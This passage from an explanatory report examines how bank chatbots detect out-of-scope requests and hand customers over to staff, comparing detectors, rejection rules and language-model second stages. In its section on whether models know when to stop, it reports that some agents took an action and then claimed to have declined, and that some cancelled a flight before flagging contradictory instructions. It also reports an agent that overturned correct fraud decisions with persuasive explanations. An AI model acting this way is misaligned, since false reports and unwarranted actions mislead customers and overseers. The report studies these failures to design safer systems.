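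In the 18 scenarios with new classes, the perfect detector's median recall was below 0.93, so in at least half of them it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. All the missed errors were on familiar images. The detector's precision was always 1, because a classifier is always wrong about a class it doesn't have. On altered images, recall was even lower, and precision also fell because the classifier had labelled many of them correctly.

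The recall depends on the share of unfamiliar inputs in the test. In the bank example above, where 2% of requests are out of scope, a perfect detector would have a recall of only about 0.2.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, including the softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores, across the 54 scenarios. Their ranking depended on whether they were judged on detecting novelty or errors. One of them, Outside-the-Box, draws a box around the features of each class and rejects anything that falls outside. It clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for unfamiliar images. A bank that picked its detector by AUROC on unfamiliar requests could therefore pick the wrong one for preventing errors.

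A simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost no loss of precision, when it was built without the training images that the classifier got wrong. A bank could easily do the same by dropping misclassified training phrases from the detector's stored examples.

### High confidence where no answer is right

Supporters of a separate detector can accept this argument and still object to relying on the intent model's confidence. The assistant always makes an error when it acts on an out-of-scope request, and the model can be most confident on these requests.

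*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can happen even when the classifier has learned its training data perfectly. Suppose that 90% of messages worded like the one about the dead mother come from customers with a need that no intent covers, 8% from customers closing their own accounts and 2% from customers who want a balance. The training data contains only the last two groups. A perfect model of that data gives account closure a probability of 8 / (8 + 2), or 80%, but closure is the right answer for only 8% of these messages.

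Calibrating the model on supported requests would not help, because 80% is the correct figure for those. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that any fixed confidence threshold leads to wrong decisions in some cases.

Li and colleagues, who ran the experiment with dogs and cats described in section 2, distinguish uncertainty about which label applies from uncertainty about whether any does. They tested 14 image classifiers, setting thresholds that let 95% of familiar images through. On average, scores based on the classifiers' outputs missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar images.

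In their language test, the same kinds of score missed over 95% of the sentence pairs from a dataset called SNLI. This result is less damaging than it looks. SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model could have classified many of those pairs correctly. Guérin and colleagues warn against counting every such pair as a miss.

Cheng and colleagues tested this more directly. They took the threshold set for a 5% error rate on CLINC150 and made 10% of the requests out of scope. The error rate rose to 14.1%, which implies that the threshold accepted about 96% of the out-of-scope requests. The test puts confidence scores at a disadvantage, because the classifier's error rate was already so close to 5% that the threshold accepted nearly everything. A stricter threshold would have caught more out-of-scope requests, but a developer who sets the threshold using only supported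 requests cannot tell that it needs to be stricter.

Unfamiliar wording also raised the error rate. When the researchers swapped two neighbouring letters in one word of each request, the error rate on CLINC150 rose from 4.9% to 19.4%, and the assistant still accepted 98.9% of the requests. The confidence score worked better on BANKING77, where the share accepted fell from 89.6% to 74.0%, but the error rate still rose from 2.7% to 6.0%.

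One answer is to train the error predictor on unfamiliar examples too. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, did this for a system that answers questions about a text. The system could answer 56% of a mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions while getting 80% of its answers right, compared with 48% when it relied on its own probabilities. The training helped even when the unfamiliar examples came from a different source than those in the test. For a bank, this suggests that a collection of old out-of-scope requests could be useful even if none of them are about bereavement.

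Another answer is the "none of these" class from section 1, also called a fallback. In *Lost in the Fallback*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four decision models on requests with fifteen ordinary options and one fallback. They ran each request twice, once with its correct category on the list and once with that category left off, which made the fallback correct. In a separate test, one model, Intern, identified the correct category for 329 requests. It got 97.9% of these right when the category was on the list, but only 23.1% when the fallback was correct.

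That was an extreme case, on a dataset of general questions. On BANKING77, the best of the four models chose the fallback correctly about 97% of the time and the worst about 50%. The researchers had also told the models which categories the fallback covered, which a bank cannot do for requests it hasn't foreseen.

### Rejecting both kinds of request

Narasimhan and colleagues derive a single rule for rejecting unfamiliar requests and likely errors on familiar ones. It uses three costs, scaled to add up to 1:

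- c_in, for rejecting a familiar request
- c_out, for accepting an unfamiliar one
- w = 1 − c_in − c_out, for misclassifying a familiar request

Let P_in(x) be the probability of message x among familiar requests and P_out(x) its probability among unfamiliar ones. Rejecting x costs c_in × P_in(x). Accepting it costs w × P_in(x) × (1 − confidence) + c_out × P_out(x). After dividing both by P_in(x), the best rule is to reject when:

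w × (1 − confidence) + c_out × P_out(x) / P_in(x) > c_in

If c_out is 0, the formula depends only on the confidence and becomes Chow's rule. It becomes a pure novelty detector, which uses only the ratio of probabilities, if w is 0. Otherwise, a request needs higher confidence to avoid escalation the more typical it is of unfamiliar requests.

The table applies the rule with invented figures, using c_in = 0.15, c_out = 0.35 and w = 0.5.

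| Message | Confidence | P_out / P_in | Left side of the rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Close my account and tell me what's left in it" | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.127 | Accept |
| "Card thing again" | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.307 | Reject |
| "My mother has died, what happens to her account?" | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.295 | Reject |
| The same message, with higher confidence | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.180 | Reject |

Nobody knows P_out, because it describes requests that the bank hasn't seen. Narasimhan and colleagues offer two ways round this. The simpler one puts an existing confidence score and an existing novelty score into the formula. They prove that the result is close to optimal if the confidence score is accurate and the novelty score approximates the ratio of probabilities. The nearest-neighbour distance from section 2, for example, isn't guaranteed to approximate that ratio.

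The other method learns the ratio from an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, plus a sample known to be familiar. A bank already has both, since its live traffic is the mixture and its training phrases are the familiar sample.

The formula also has no penalty for rejecting an unfamiliar request. Rejected requests take up employees' time, so Narasimhan and colleagues limit the total share of requests that can be rejected. Unlike learning to defer, their method doesn't model whether the person who receives a request will get it right.

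### Image results and the evidence for text

Narasimhan and colleagues tested the rule on image classifiers, with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images. They gave accepting an unfamiliar image three times the weight of misclassifying a familiar one, and averaged the weighted error over different rejection rates.

The results depended heavily on the novelty score. One score used the size of the image's embedding. When the familiar data was CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, the combined rule with this score beat plain confidence on all five unfamiliar collections in the main test. On house numbers, for instance, the average penalty fell from 0.318 to 0.223. When the familiar data was the larger ImageNet collection, the same combination did worse than plain confidence on all eight unfamiliar collections. A different score, based on the part of the embedding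 that familiar images rarely use, beat plain confidence on five of the eight and did worse on three.

The version that learns from a mixture performed best on five of seven datasets when 10% of the mixture was unfamiliar images of the same kind as in the test. When the unfamiliar training images were of a different kind, the simpler version often did better. This favours regular retraining on recent traffic, since customers' out-of-scope requests may change.

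Gains were much smaller in a later test. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) compared the simpler combined rule with plain confidence, this time with all errors weighted equally. With embedding size as the novelty score, the two performed almost identically on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the combined rule did slightly worse with either novelty score. The different weights may explain part of the disagreement, because a rule that uses novelty helps most when accepting an unfamiliar input carries an especially heavy penalty.

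Li, Sha and colleagues prefer two separate thresholds, one for novelty and one for confidence, and accept an input only if it passes both. The system can therefore catch a confident answer to an unfamiliar input as well as an uncertain answer to a familiar one. On CIFAR-100, the best F1 score for accepting correct answers rose from 57.0% to 59.2% when the unfamiliar images were far from the familiar classes, but only from 67.4% to 67.7% when they were near.

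Even these figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the best pair of thresholds on the test images themselves. In a separate experiment, they chose the thresholds on one kind of unfamiliar image and tested them on another. F1 was 24.4% with confidence alone, 24.9% with novelty alone and 26.0% with both. With thresholds chosen on the test images, using both would have reached 31.9%, so the choice of thresholds affected F1 more than adding a second check did.

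Neither Guérin and colleagues nor Narasimhan and colleagues tested text. The closest equivalent for intents is IBM's discounted confidence from section 2. It caught more out-of-scope requests than a threshold on confidence alone, with almost no loss of accuracy on supported requests. So combining the two signals can work on text, at least with IBM's components, though IBM did not compare its formula with the optimal rule.

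Other systems for text still rely on the intent model's uncertainty alone. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (2024) rejects requests when the model is too uncertain and treats them as out of scope. This works for vague messages, but the model can have little uncertainty about a near request, such as the one in section 1 about improving a credit score.

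## The case for letting a language model take the unfamiliar request first

A detector with a fixed threshold sends employees many requests that the assistant could have handled. The bank receives 10,000 requests a day, 200 of them out of scope. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a catch rate of 70%, its detector would flag 490 supported requests and 140 out-of-scope ones, so more than three quarters of the flags would waste an employee's time.

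Some developers would therefore have a general language model process the flagged requests first. It can often identify "My plastic's gone walkabout" as a report of a lost card, even if no training phrase resembles it. It may also correctly classify the message about the dead mother as matching none of the bank's intents. If a message is unclear, the model can send the customer a question. These developers would send an employee only the requests that the model cannot resolve.

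### UDRIL step by step

Zaera and colleagues built a system of this kind, called UDRIL, around an intent model already in commercial use. The model is DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, and it learns only the supported intents.

The detector approximates DistilBERT's embedding of each message as a blend of representative points. These points form a compact "dictionary" learned from the training requests. The distance between the approximation and the original embedding, called the reconstruction error, tends to be low for ordinary requests and higher for unfamiliar or misclassified ones. If the error exceeds a threshold, UDRIL forwards the message to a language model.

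The language model, Llama 3.1-8B, is a small model from Meta. It receives the message and written descriptions of DistilBERT's three most probable intents, and either picks one of them or answers "out of scope". For the message about the missing plastic, the three might be transferring money, checking a balance and reporting a lost card. Llama can pick reporting a lost card without involving an employee. But if the correct intent is DistilBERT's fourth choice, Llama can't select it.

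Zaera and colleagues fine-tuned Llama without any real out-of-scope requests. They used five training requests for each intent, each in two versions. In one version, Llama was given DistilBERT's candidates and had to choose the correct intent. In the other, it was given three wrong intents, drawn at random, and had to answer "out of scope". But random intents are usually easy to reject. The bereavement message would arrive with account closure at the top of the candidate list, which would make it harder to reject than most of the training examples.

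The main test used 6,492 real messages from users of the company's assistant. The researchers labelled the messages by hand, using a set of 42 intents. The table shows the results when every message went to Llama.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate for out-of-scope requests | 40.3% | 69.8% |
| Share of "out of scope" answers that were correct | 51.4% | 50.8% |
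| Accuracy on supported requests | 76.8% | 85.6% |

The detector did not contribute to this improvement, because it forwarded every message in both tests. The fine-tuned system caught 69.8% of out-of-scope requests, and the detector can't raise that rate, because any out-of-scope message it doesn't forward gets one of the 42 intents. About half of the system's "out of scope" answers were wrong, so if each one led to a handover, about half the handovers would be unnecessary.

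The detector saves computation. With the fine-tuned Llama, the overall F1 score stayed between 0.850 and 0.857 whether UDRIL forwarded few messages or all of them. Without fine-tuning, forwarding more messages to Llama lowered the score from 0.831 to 0.748.

Zaera and colleagues also used the three datasets in HINT3. At the most generous of three thresholds, the detector forwarded 96% to 98% of out-of-scope requests to Llama, but the whole system caught only 74% to 84%, so most of the misses occurred at the Llama stage.

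### A newer model, and what it costs

*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compares a more recent model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, with a RoBERTa classifier on CLINC150. The classifier was trained on the dataset. Haiku had no training on the task, but it was given the list of intents and could answer "out of scope". The false-alarm rates in the table were calculated from the published catch rates and F1 scores.

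| | RoBERTa, trained | Claude Haiku 4.5, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 58.1% | 85.6% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| Accuracy on supported requests | 96.0% | 89.2% |
| Median delay | 2.4 milliseconds | 981 milliseconds |
| Price per 1,000 requests | – | $0.25 |

Haiku would be a poor replacement for the intent model, because it got nearly three times as many supported requests wrong. It looks more useful as a second stage. If it did as well on the bank's 630 flagged requests as it did on CLINC150, it would pass 120 out-of-scope requests and 17 supported ones to employees, reducing handovers from 630 to 137. But it would also give a wrong intent to 20 out-of-scope requests and 36 supported ones, all of which would otherwise have gone to an employee.

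Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the action. At £6 per handover, the bank saves £2,958 a day. If each of the 56 errors shows someone an unwanted balance, at £8 each, they cost £448. If each one closes an account by mistake, at £60 each, they cost £3,360, and the bank would have done better to send everything to staff. The break-even point is about £53 per error. These figures favour handovers by assuming that employees make no mistakes. They may also favour the model, because flagged requests are probably harder than the average request in CLINC150, and Haiku may have seen that dataset, public since 2019, in training.

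The price of the language model barely affects the sum, because 630 calls would cost about 16 cents. Delay matters more, since one in twenty Haiku requests took longer than 1.8 seconds and IBM's platform allows only 10 milliseconds. But a second or two is short compared with the wait for an employee, and only customers with flagged requests have to wait.

A language model also adapts more easily when the bank adds an intent. Rodrigues and Vas trained RoBERTa on 75 of CLINC150's intents and tested it on the other 75, where it scored 0% because it could not output a label it had never learned. Haiku, given only the lists of intents, scored about 94% on both halves. To handle bereavement requests, a bank could add one line to Haiku's instructions, but it would have to write new training phrases for the intent model and retrain it.

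### Asking the customer

UDRIL judges a single message, but the first message often lacks the information anyone would need to judge it. Someone who tells a bank that £200 has gone from their account may have had a card stolen, fallen for a scam or quarrelled with a shop. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant at the British bank NatWest that asks questions until it can sort such cases into fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive. Its instructions include the bank's policies, the order in which to investigate, and a list of things it must not do. The assistant then summarises the key facts and routes the case to a specialist team.

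A second language model checks the conversation for reasons to end the automated chat, such as signs that the customer is vulnerable or wants to stop. If it finds one, it directs the customer to another channel, such as a specialist team's phone line. A detector that scores only the wording of the request may miss these reasons, because they concern the customer's situation.

Atreya and colleagues tested the assistant on about 3,000 simulated conversations based on old cases. A language model played each customer, using the transcript of the original phone call and details of the transaction. Classification accuracy was 20.0% to 30.6% higher than with the old phone menu, depending on which language model ran the assistant, and GPT-5 had the largest gain. When the bank's experts held the conversations, the gain was 16.0%. The researchers report only the gains over the old system, so a reader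 can't tell how many customers would still reach the wrong team.

The handover model's precision and recall were both above 90%, but the researchers measured them with a set of trigger phrases, and real customers may express distress less plainly. Even at 90% recall, one in ten customers who needed a person would stay in the automated chat. None of these results comes from live customers. Live customers may also answer questions less helpfully than simulated ones, which have a transcript to draw on.

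*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a live assistant on a financial platform, in which a language model chooses between giving an approved answer, asking a question and handing over to a person. After the launch, reviewers assessed 1,508 conversations from the new assistant and 1,508 from its predecessor, which only retrieved answers. They judged 89.52% of the new assistant's conversations correct, against 79.00% of the old one's. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the two systems served different entry points and the company did not assign customers at random, so customers at one entry point may have had easier questions. The reviews also provide little evidence about handovers in particular, which a field experiment at Alibaba examined (see section 6).

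A clarifying question only helps if the customer can supply what is missing, as the sender of "Card thing again" probably can. For the bereavement message, no answer will produce a supported intent, though asking whether the account is the customer's own would at least reveal that closure is the wrong intent. The assistant then has to stop asking and pass the customer to a person.

Models also need to learn when to ask a question. Wu and colleagues' original model answered one customer's "Unfreeze my withdrawal" with a generic question, although an approved article covered the request. When another customer's money seemed to vanish after a transfer, the model gave an overly specific answer instead of asking for details. The researchers then trained it on 117 pairs of better and worse decisions, including both kinds of mistake. Of the 200 conversations set aside for testing, the trained model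 got every turn right in 181, up from 173 before the training.

*Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of how such questions affect users, cautions that asking people about their preferences does not guarantee a correct recommendation. It suggests that developers also measure how much people rely on the assistant afterwards. Someone who has answered two sensible questions may then be less inclined to doubt a wrong answer.

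The assistant can also ask an employee its question. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) gives the example of a customer with two active orders who mentions cancelling only one. The assistant sends an employee a short question with a few fixed options, then completes the task itself. If nobody replies in time, it uses a default. This takes less staff time than a handover, but the default has to be harmless, since it will apply most often when employees are busy. A sensible default for a bank would be to leave an account open rather than close it.

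### Fixed rules for the handover

Developers who don't trust a language model to decide when a person should take over can let it propose a handover and have ordinary code make the decision. In Wu and colleagues' assistant, the code tracks how many clarifying questions the model has asked and whether the customer has requested a person, and it resets both when the subject changes. One mention of "agent" therefore does not have to end the automated chat, and the model cannot keep asking questions indefinitely.

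*READY or Not* (2026) uses a simpler rule. The system accepts a decision if its score reaches a threshold, and otherwise sends it to a person for review. Developers choose the threshold on one set of cases, aiming five percentage points above the reliability they need, and freeze it before the final test. The bank can then test exactly the rule it will use, which is difficult if the model judges each handover afresh.

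Under the CHAP protocol, the assistant must categorize its reason for declining to act, such as insufficient evidence, a conflict with policy or a limit on its authority. A separate coordinator records the reason and opens the case for an employee. A rise in one category can point to a gap in the assistant's knowledge or its policies.

Fixed rules can also stop customers from talking a model into a handover. In an example from *XYEval* (2026), an airline passenger demands compensation for a flight that has already landed. The agent declines because the policy forbids a refund, but makes a pointless transfer when the passenger insists on a supervisor. A rule could block that transfer, but it might also force a bereaved customer to ask for a person three times. A bank should therefore be more willing to let rules add handovers than prevent them.

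Rules can restrict answers as well. A language model that replies freely to the bereavement message might confidently promise something the bank doesn't offer. Wu and colleagues' model must base its answers on approved articles and on rules matched to the customer's circumstances. NatWest's assistant writes its own replies, but a filter checks them for invented content. In tests, the filter was more than 95% accurate.

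### Shared blind spots and persuasive mistakes

A second stage can only correct errors that reach it. UDRIL's detector reuses DistilBERT's features, so it has the weakness described in section 2 and may never pass the bereavement message to Llama. DistilBERT also chooses the three candidates that Llama receives. A detector built on a language model's own hidden layers (section 5) would depend less on the intent model, though it could then miss the same requests that the language model gets wrong.

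A language model may also overrule an intent model that was right. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes an AI agent that investigated 60 cases after a classifier had judged them. The agent reversed eight of the classifier's decisions, six of them wrongly. It often wrote a coherent explanation even when it replaced a correct decision with an incorrect one. An employee who reads only the explanation would have little reason to object.

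The researchers then tried sending a case to a person when the agent's answer differed from a confident classifier's, or when the agent returned a request for help. This rule escalated two cases, and the agent had got both wrong. The sample is tiny and the researchers chose the rule after seeing the errors, but a bank can easily record disagreements between the two stages. The bank could refer any disagreement about an account closure to an employee, and accept the language model's choice when the only risk is showing the wrong balance.

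### Whether language models know when to stop

The strongest objection is that language models are worse at declining a task than at carrying it out. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ by one detail, so that the model should act in the first but refuse or ask a question in the second. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the first kind correctly and 59.1% of the second. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs.

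Out-of-scope requests most resemble the tasks for which the model lacked a suitable tool. This was the easiest category. The models got both versions right in 67% of pairs on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 96.7%. The models did worse when information was missing or contradictory. Seven of them cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the tests that called for restraint, the model carried out the action and then claimed to have declined. A bank therefore has to check what the assistant did, as well as what it told the customer.

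The models also refused about as often on tasks where an action would change something (63%) as on tasks that were only requests for information (62%). Under Chow's rule, they should hand over more readily when an error would do more harm.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, studied this trade-off with tasks such as predicting loan approvals and hotel cancellations. They told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be, then let it act or hand over. GPT-5-mini handed over half the time when the stated accuracy was 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, did so when it was 91%. A bank that switches models could therefore change its number of handovers sharply without meaning to.

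If a wrong answer costs four times as much as a handover, Chow's rule sets the threshold at 75%. GPT-5-mini followed this rule in 64.7% of cases, and in 87.1% when its instructions included the costs and it had more time to reason. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then fine-tuned another model, Qwen3.5-9B, until it made the right choice almost every time, even on a dataset it hadn't trained on. But the prompt contained the accuracy figure, so the model only had to multiply two numbers and compare the result with a third. When they removed the figure, it was right about 84% of the time. If the bank has a reliable estimate of accuracy, a line of code can do the same comparison, and fine-tuning won't provide that estimate if the bank lacks one.

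More reasoning does not always help. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of steps before they answer, with versions of the same models without that training. The reasoning models were worse at recognising questions they could not answer.

One remedy is to run a separate check. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) does this for tax questions, using one call to a language model to work on the answer and another to look for contradictions in the question. If the second call finds a contradiction, it overrides the first. This recovered 70% to 83% of the cases in which the system should have declined to answer, and lowered accuracy on sound questions by at most 5.1 percentage points. Because this check looks for contradictions, a bank would need a version that checks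 whether any supported intent covers the request.

Newer models do well when a written policy tells them to hand a case to a person. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 132 customer-service cases, 34 of which required them to involve a manager. The model had to make the right decision, perform the required checks and notify the manager. Gemini 3.8 Flash did all this in 96.3% of conversations about the 34 cases, Claude Fable 5.1 in 94.4%, GPT-6 Astra in 91.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 90.1%. The weakest model, MiniMax M3, did so in 17.1%.

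On this test, GPT-5.5 completed 93.3% of the conversations that required a manager. In *AgentAbstain*, where it had to detect the problem itself, it stopped correctly in about 60% of the pairs whose ordinary version it had completed. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, but an unfamiliar request is more like the *AgentAbstain* cases, because a bank that had foreseen the bereavement message could have written a rule for it.

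Deng and colleagues also varied how the simulated customers behaved. Some kept asking why a problem had occurred after the assistant had fixed it. Most models could not see the cause and offered a manager, which created handovers that the policy didn't call for. Other customers gave up as soon as they heard a refusal. With these customers, 14 of the models completed 47.7% of the cases that required a manager, down from 71.6%, mostly because the customers said "never mind" and left before the assistant had taken a phone number or notified anyone. An assistant that starts the handover before delivering the bad news would lose fewer of these customers.

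## How many unfamiliar requests a detector catches

A language model or an employee can only correct a request that the detector has flagged, so the value of the arrangement depends on the catch rate. Published catch rates vary widely, even within one paper. In *SCOPE*, the same type of detector caught 94% of unsupported requests in one test and 4% in another. In both tests, the detector had a mathematical guarantee on its false-alarm rate but not on its catch rate.

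### How SCOPE scores a message

Li, Wang and colleagues start with a general language model and leave it unchanged. As the model reads a message, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, which is a word or part of a word. The detector takes the list for the last token at one layer, z, and turns it into a score:

score = σ(w · z + b)

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The weights w and the constant b come from logistic regression on requests that the service supports and a sample of requests that it doesn't. This is a linear readout because it only multiplies the numbers by weights and adds them up. The researchers train one readout per layer and keep the layer with the highest AUROC on further examples.

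On the researchers' hardware, the readout raised the time to process a message only from 9.6 to 9.8 milliseconds. But a bank with a small intent model would also have to run the language model.

### The bound on false alarms

The next step sets the threshold using supported requests alone. Suppose the bank keeps back 999 supported requests for this purpose and wants a false-alarm rate of 5%. It sorts their scores and puts the threshold at about the 950th lowest. A new supported request is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, and only 50 or 51 of those places are above the threshold, depending on how the bank rounds. With M calibration requests and a target of ε, the general rule is:

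false-alarm rate ≤ ε + 1 / (M + 1)

For the bank, the limit is 5.1%. This method, conformal calibration, works with any score. Even a detector that assigned random scores would meet the limit, but it would catch only about 5% of out-of-scope requests.

The main assumption behind "equally likely" is that the calibration requests and future supported requests are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. If the bank calibrates the detector in spring and customers start asking for their balance in new ways after an app redesign in autumn, the limit no longer applies.

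The guarantee also holds only on average, across customers and calibration samples. Customers who write in a second language could have a false-alarm rate of 20% while the overall rate stays at 5%, and one calibration sample may give a worse threshold than another. With a target of 5%, Li, Wang and colleagues measured false-alarm rates between 1.1% and 8.6% on five datasets.

### A running test for too many flags

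SCOPE also monitors the flags over time. A running total starts at 1, and every message multiplies it by one of two numbers:

- after a flag, p₁ / ε̄
- after a message without a flag, (1 − p₁) / (1 − ε̄)

Here ε̄ is the limit on the false alarm rate and p₁ is a higher flag rate that the developer chooses in advance. With a limit of 5.1% and the researchers' usual p₁ of 30%, each flagged message multiplies the total by 5.9 and each unflagged message multiplies it by 0.74. If the true flag rate is within the limit, the total does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The bank can therefore check the total after every message without raising the chance of a false alert.

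Each stream in the experiments contained only one kind of text, but real traffic is mixed. In the example from section 4, the bank's detector flags 630 of 10,000 requests a day, or 6.3%. With p₁ at 30%, the total tends to grow only when the flag rate is above about 15%, so the bank would probably get no alert. If it lowered p₁ to 6.3%, it would need roughly 3,300 messages to get an alert, or a third of a day's traffic. Even then, the bank could not tell from the alert whether customers were asking for new things or asking for the usual things in new words.

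### Why the same method cannot bound misses

The calibration data contain only supported requests, whose scores do not determine how unsupported requests will score. Two banks could therefore have the same calibration data and threshold but very different miss rates. If every unsupported request at the first bank is about a newspaper delivery and scores above the threshold, the detector catches them all. If those at the second bank all come from bereaved relatives and score like ordinary account closures, it catches only about 5%.

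A bank with a sample of out-of-scope requests could calibrate on those instead, setting the threshold so that only 5% of them fall below it. This would limit misses among future requests that are exchangeable with the sample, but not among kinds of request that nobody had collected, which are the ones the detector is meant to catch. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore offer no bound on misses and measure how many unfamiliar texts each detector catches.

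### Six conditions, from translation data to paraphrases

They did so in six conditions, comparing the linear readout with other ways of scoring the same hidden layer. They set every threshold to target a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table shows the share of test texts that each of three scores flagged.

| Supported texts | Test texts | Linear readout | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest-neighbour distance |
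|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Sentences from a translation dataset | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a reasoning test | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Travel requests | Banking requests | 94% | 92% | 67% |
| 38 banking intents | 39 other banking intents | 4% | 18% | 9% |
| 38 banking intents | Paraphrases of supported requests | 13% | 100% | 73% |
| Film reviews | More film reviews | 6% | 5% | 5% |

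The first four rows show catch rates. In the last two, every flag is a false alarm, because the service supports the request or the text comes from the familiar source.

The sentence pairs show how misleading AUROC can be. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.84 on them but caught none of them. Most of the pairs scored higher than a typical newsgroup post, but none reached the threshold, which was set so that only the most unusual 5% of posts would exceed it.

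The fourth row is closest to a bank's near requests. The best score caught 18% of the requests in that row, and the linear readout flagged about as many as a random detector would. When a stream contained only these requests, the running test using the Mahalanobis distance still raised an alert in 76% of trials, so a detector can reveal a change in the stream while missing most of the individual requests.

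The catch rate a bank should expect therefore depends on its mix of out-of-scope requests. Suppose its detector, like the Mahalanobis distance in the table, caught 92% of requests from other domains and 18% of near ones. If a fifth of the bank's out-of-scope requests were near, the detector would catch 77% of them all. If four fifths were near, it would catch 33%. The 70% catch rate assumed in section 4 corresponds to a mix with about 30% near requests.

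A language model produced the paraphrases by rewording 500 banking requests without changing what the customer wanted. The Mahalanobis distance flagged all of them, and a third distance score, based on the main directions in which ordinary requests vary, flagged 89%. The guarantee does not cover these paraphrases, because they were not exchangeable with the requests used for calibration. Text from one language model also has a uniform style, so the detector would probably flag fewer requests reworded by real customers. At these rates, a bank that received 200 near requests and 200 paraphrases of supported requests would send employees 36 of the near requests and all 200 paraphrases.

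### Two results for the same dataset

In the table, the linear readout has an AUROC of 0.45 on banking intents, slightly worse than chance. But it scored 0.96 on BANKING77 in a separate comparison of detectors built on the language model Llama 2.

The most likely cause is the set of unsupported requests that the readout learned from. The Mahalanobis distance learns only from supported requests, and it scored 0.67 in the first comparison and 0.70 in the second, so the second test was probably no harder. The linear readout also learns from unsupported requests, so its score depends on how closely those resemble the unsupported requests in the test. Li, Wang and colleagues do not state where the unsupported requests in the first comparison came from. If the readout was trained and tested on the same kinds of request, a score of 0.96 is unsurprising.

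In the six conditions, the researchers kept the test texts separate from the training examples, which often came from another dataset. For example, they trained the readout for newsgroup posts on short factual questions and tested it on sentence pairs. But for the 39 unsupported banking intents, they list the training source as the unsupported side of BANKING77 itself. A readout trained on those same intents should have done much better than chance. The 0.45 would make more sense if the training examples had come from different intents or from another dataset, as they did for the paraphrases, where the readout was trained on newsgroup posts.

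Whatever the exact cause, a bank should not expect 0.96 on requests unlike those it has collected.

### Whether detectors answer the right question

Li and colleagues, whose image experiments appear in sections 2 and 3, attribute results like these to what the scores measure rather than to a poor choice of formula. A detector should establish whether an input came from a different distribution. A distance score instead measures whether the input's features are far from those of the training data, and an uncertainty score measures whether the classifier is unsure which of its labels applies.

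The classifier from section 2 that had learned only aeroplanes, cats and trucks shows that a detector can miss unfamiliar inputs even when the classifier is accurate on the classes it knows. It was right about 95% of the time on its own three classes, but dogs had almost the same features as cats, so neither kind of score could identify dogs as unfamiliar.

To find out how much of the problem lies in the features, the researchers trained an "oracle" for each of four image classifiers. The oracle is a linear classifier that stands in for the best possible detector using those features. It learns from both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector cannot do. Even so, it could not fully separate the two groups on the harder collections, and separation improved only slowly with model size. With the largest model, which had learned from internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was still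 below 0.95, where 1 is perfect, on the collection closest to the familiar images.

A second test dealt with features that do contain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. The Mahalanobis distance uses all the directions in which features vary, although only a few may separate the two groups. When the researchers limited it to the most useful directions, its AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the best directions for one collection made detection worse on others. A bank would have the same difficulty, because whatever separates requests about newspaper deliveries from banking requests is unlikely to separate a bereaved daughter's request from an account holder's.

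A better model of ordinary requests would not necessarily improve the detector. Li and colleagues give an example in which one measurement averages 0 for familiar inputs and 2 for unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A perfect model of the familiar inputs gives −2 and +2 the same score, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model, which places the familiar inputs far below 0, scores higher values as more unusual and reaches 0.92. It does better only because the unfamiliar inputs happen to have higher values, which cannot be learned from the familiar data. By Bayes' rule, the best score is the ratio P_out / P_in from section 3, which depends on the unfamiliar inputs as well as the familiar ones.

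The critique applies most directly to detectors that reuse the intent model's features. A general language model probably retains more information about each request. If the linear readout that scored 0.96 was trained on the same kinds of request it was tested on, it was in effect an oracle, and its score shows that the hidden layer contained most of the information needed to separate supported from unsupported banking intents. The Mahalanobis distance made poor use of that information because it was computed without any indication of which directions mattered.

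### Learning from some out-of-scope requests

Li and colleagues accept that examples can teach a detector which directions matter if they resemble the requests that arrive later, but they doubt that developers can usually get such examples. Rashwan and colleagues generate artificial examples instead (section 2) and set the final threshold using only supported requests, so a bank would not need any labelled out-of-scope messages.

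Xu and colleagues use real examples more sparingly. Their encoder is a small general-purpose model that they do not train further. They divide each intent's training phrases into two clusters and draw a boundary around each one, at a radius of:

r = μ + λs

Here μ is the average distance of the phrases from the cluster's centre, s is the standard deviation of those distances, and λ controls how wide the boundary is. The detector flags a request that falls outside every boundary. Out-of-scope examples only help set λ, so the detector has little opportunity to memorise particular topics.

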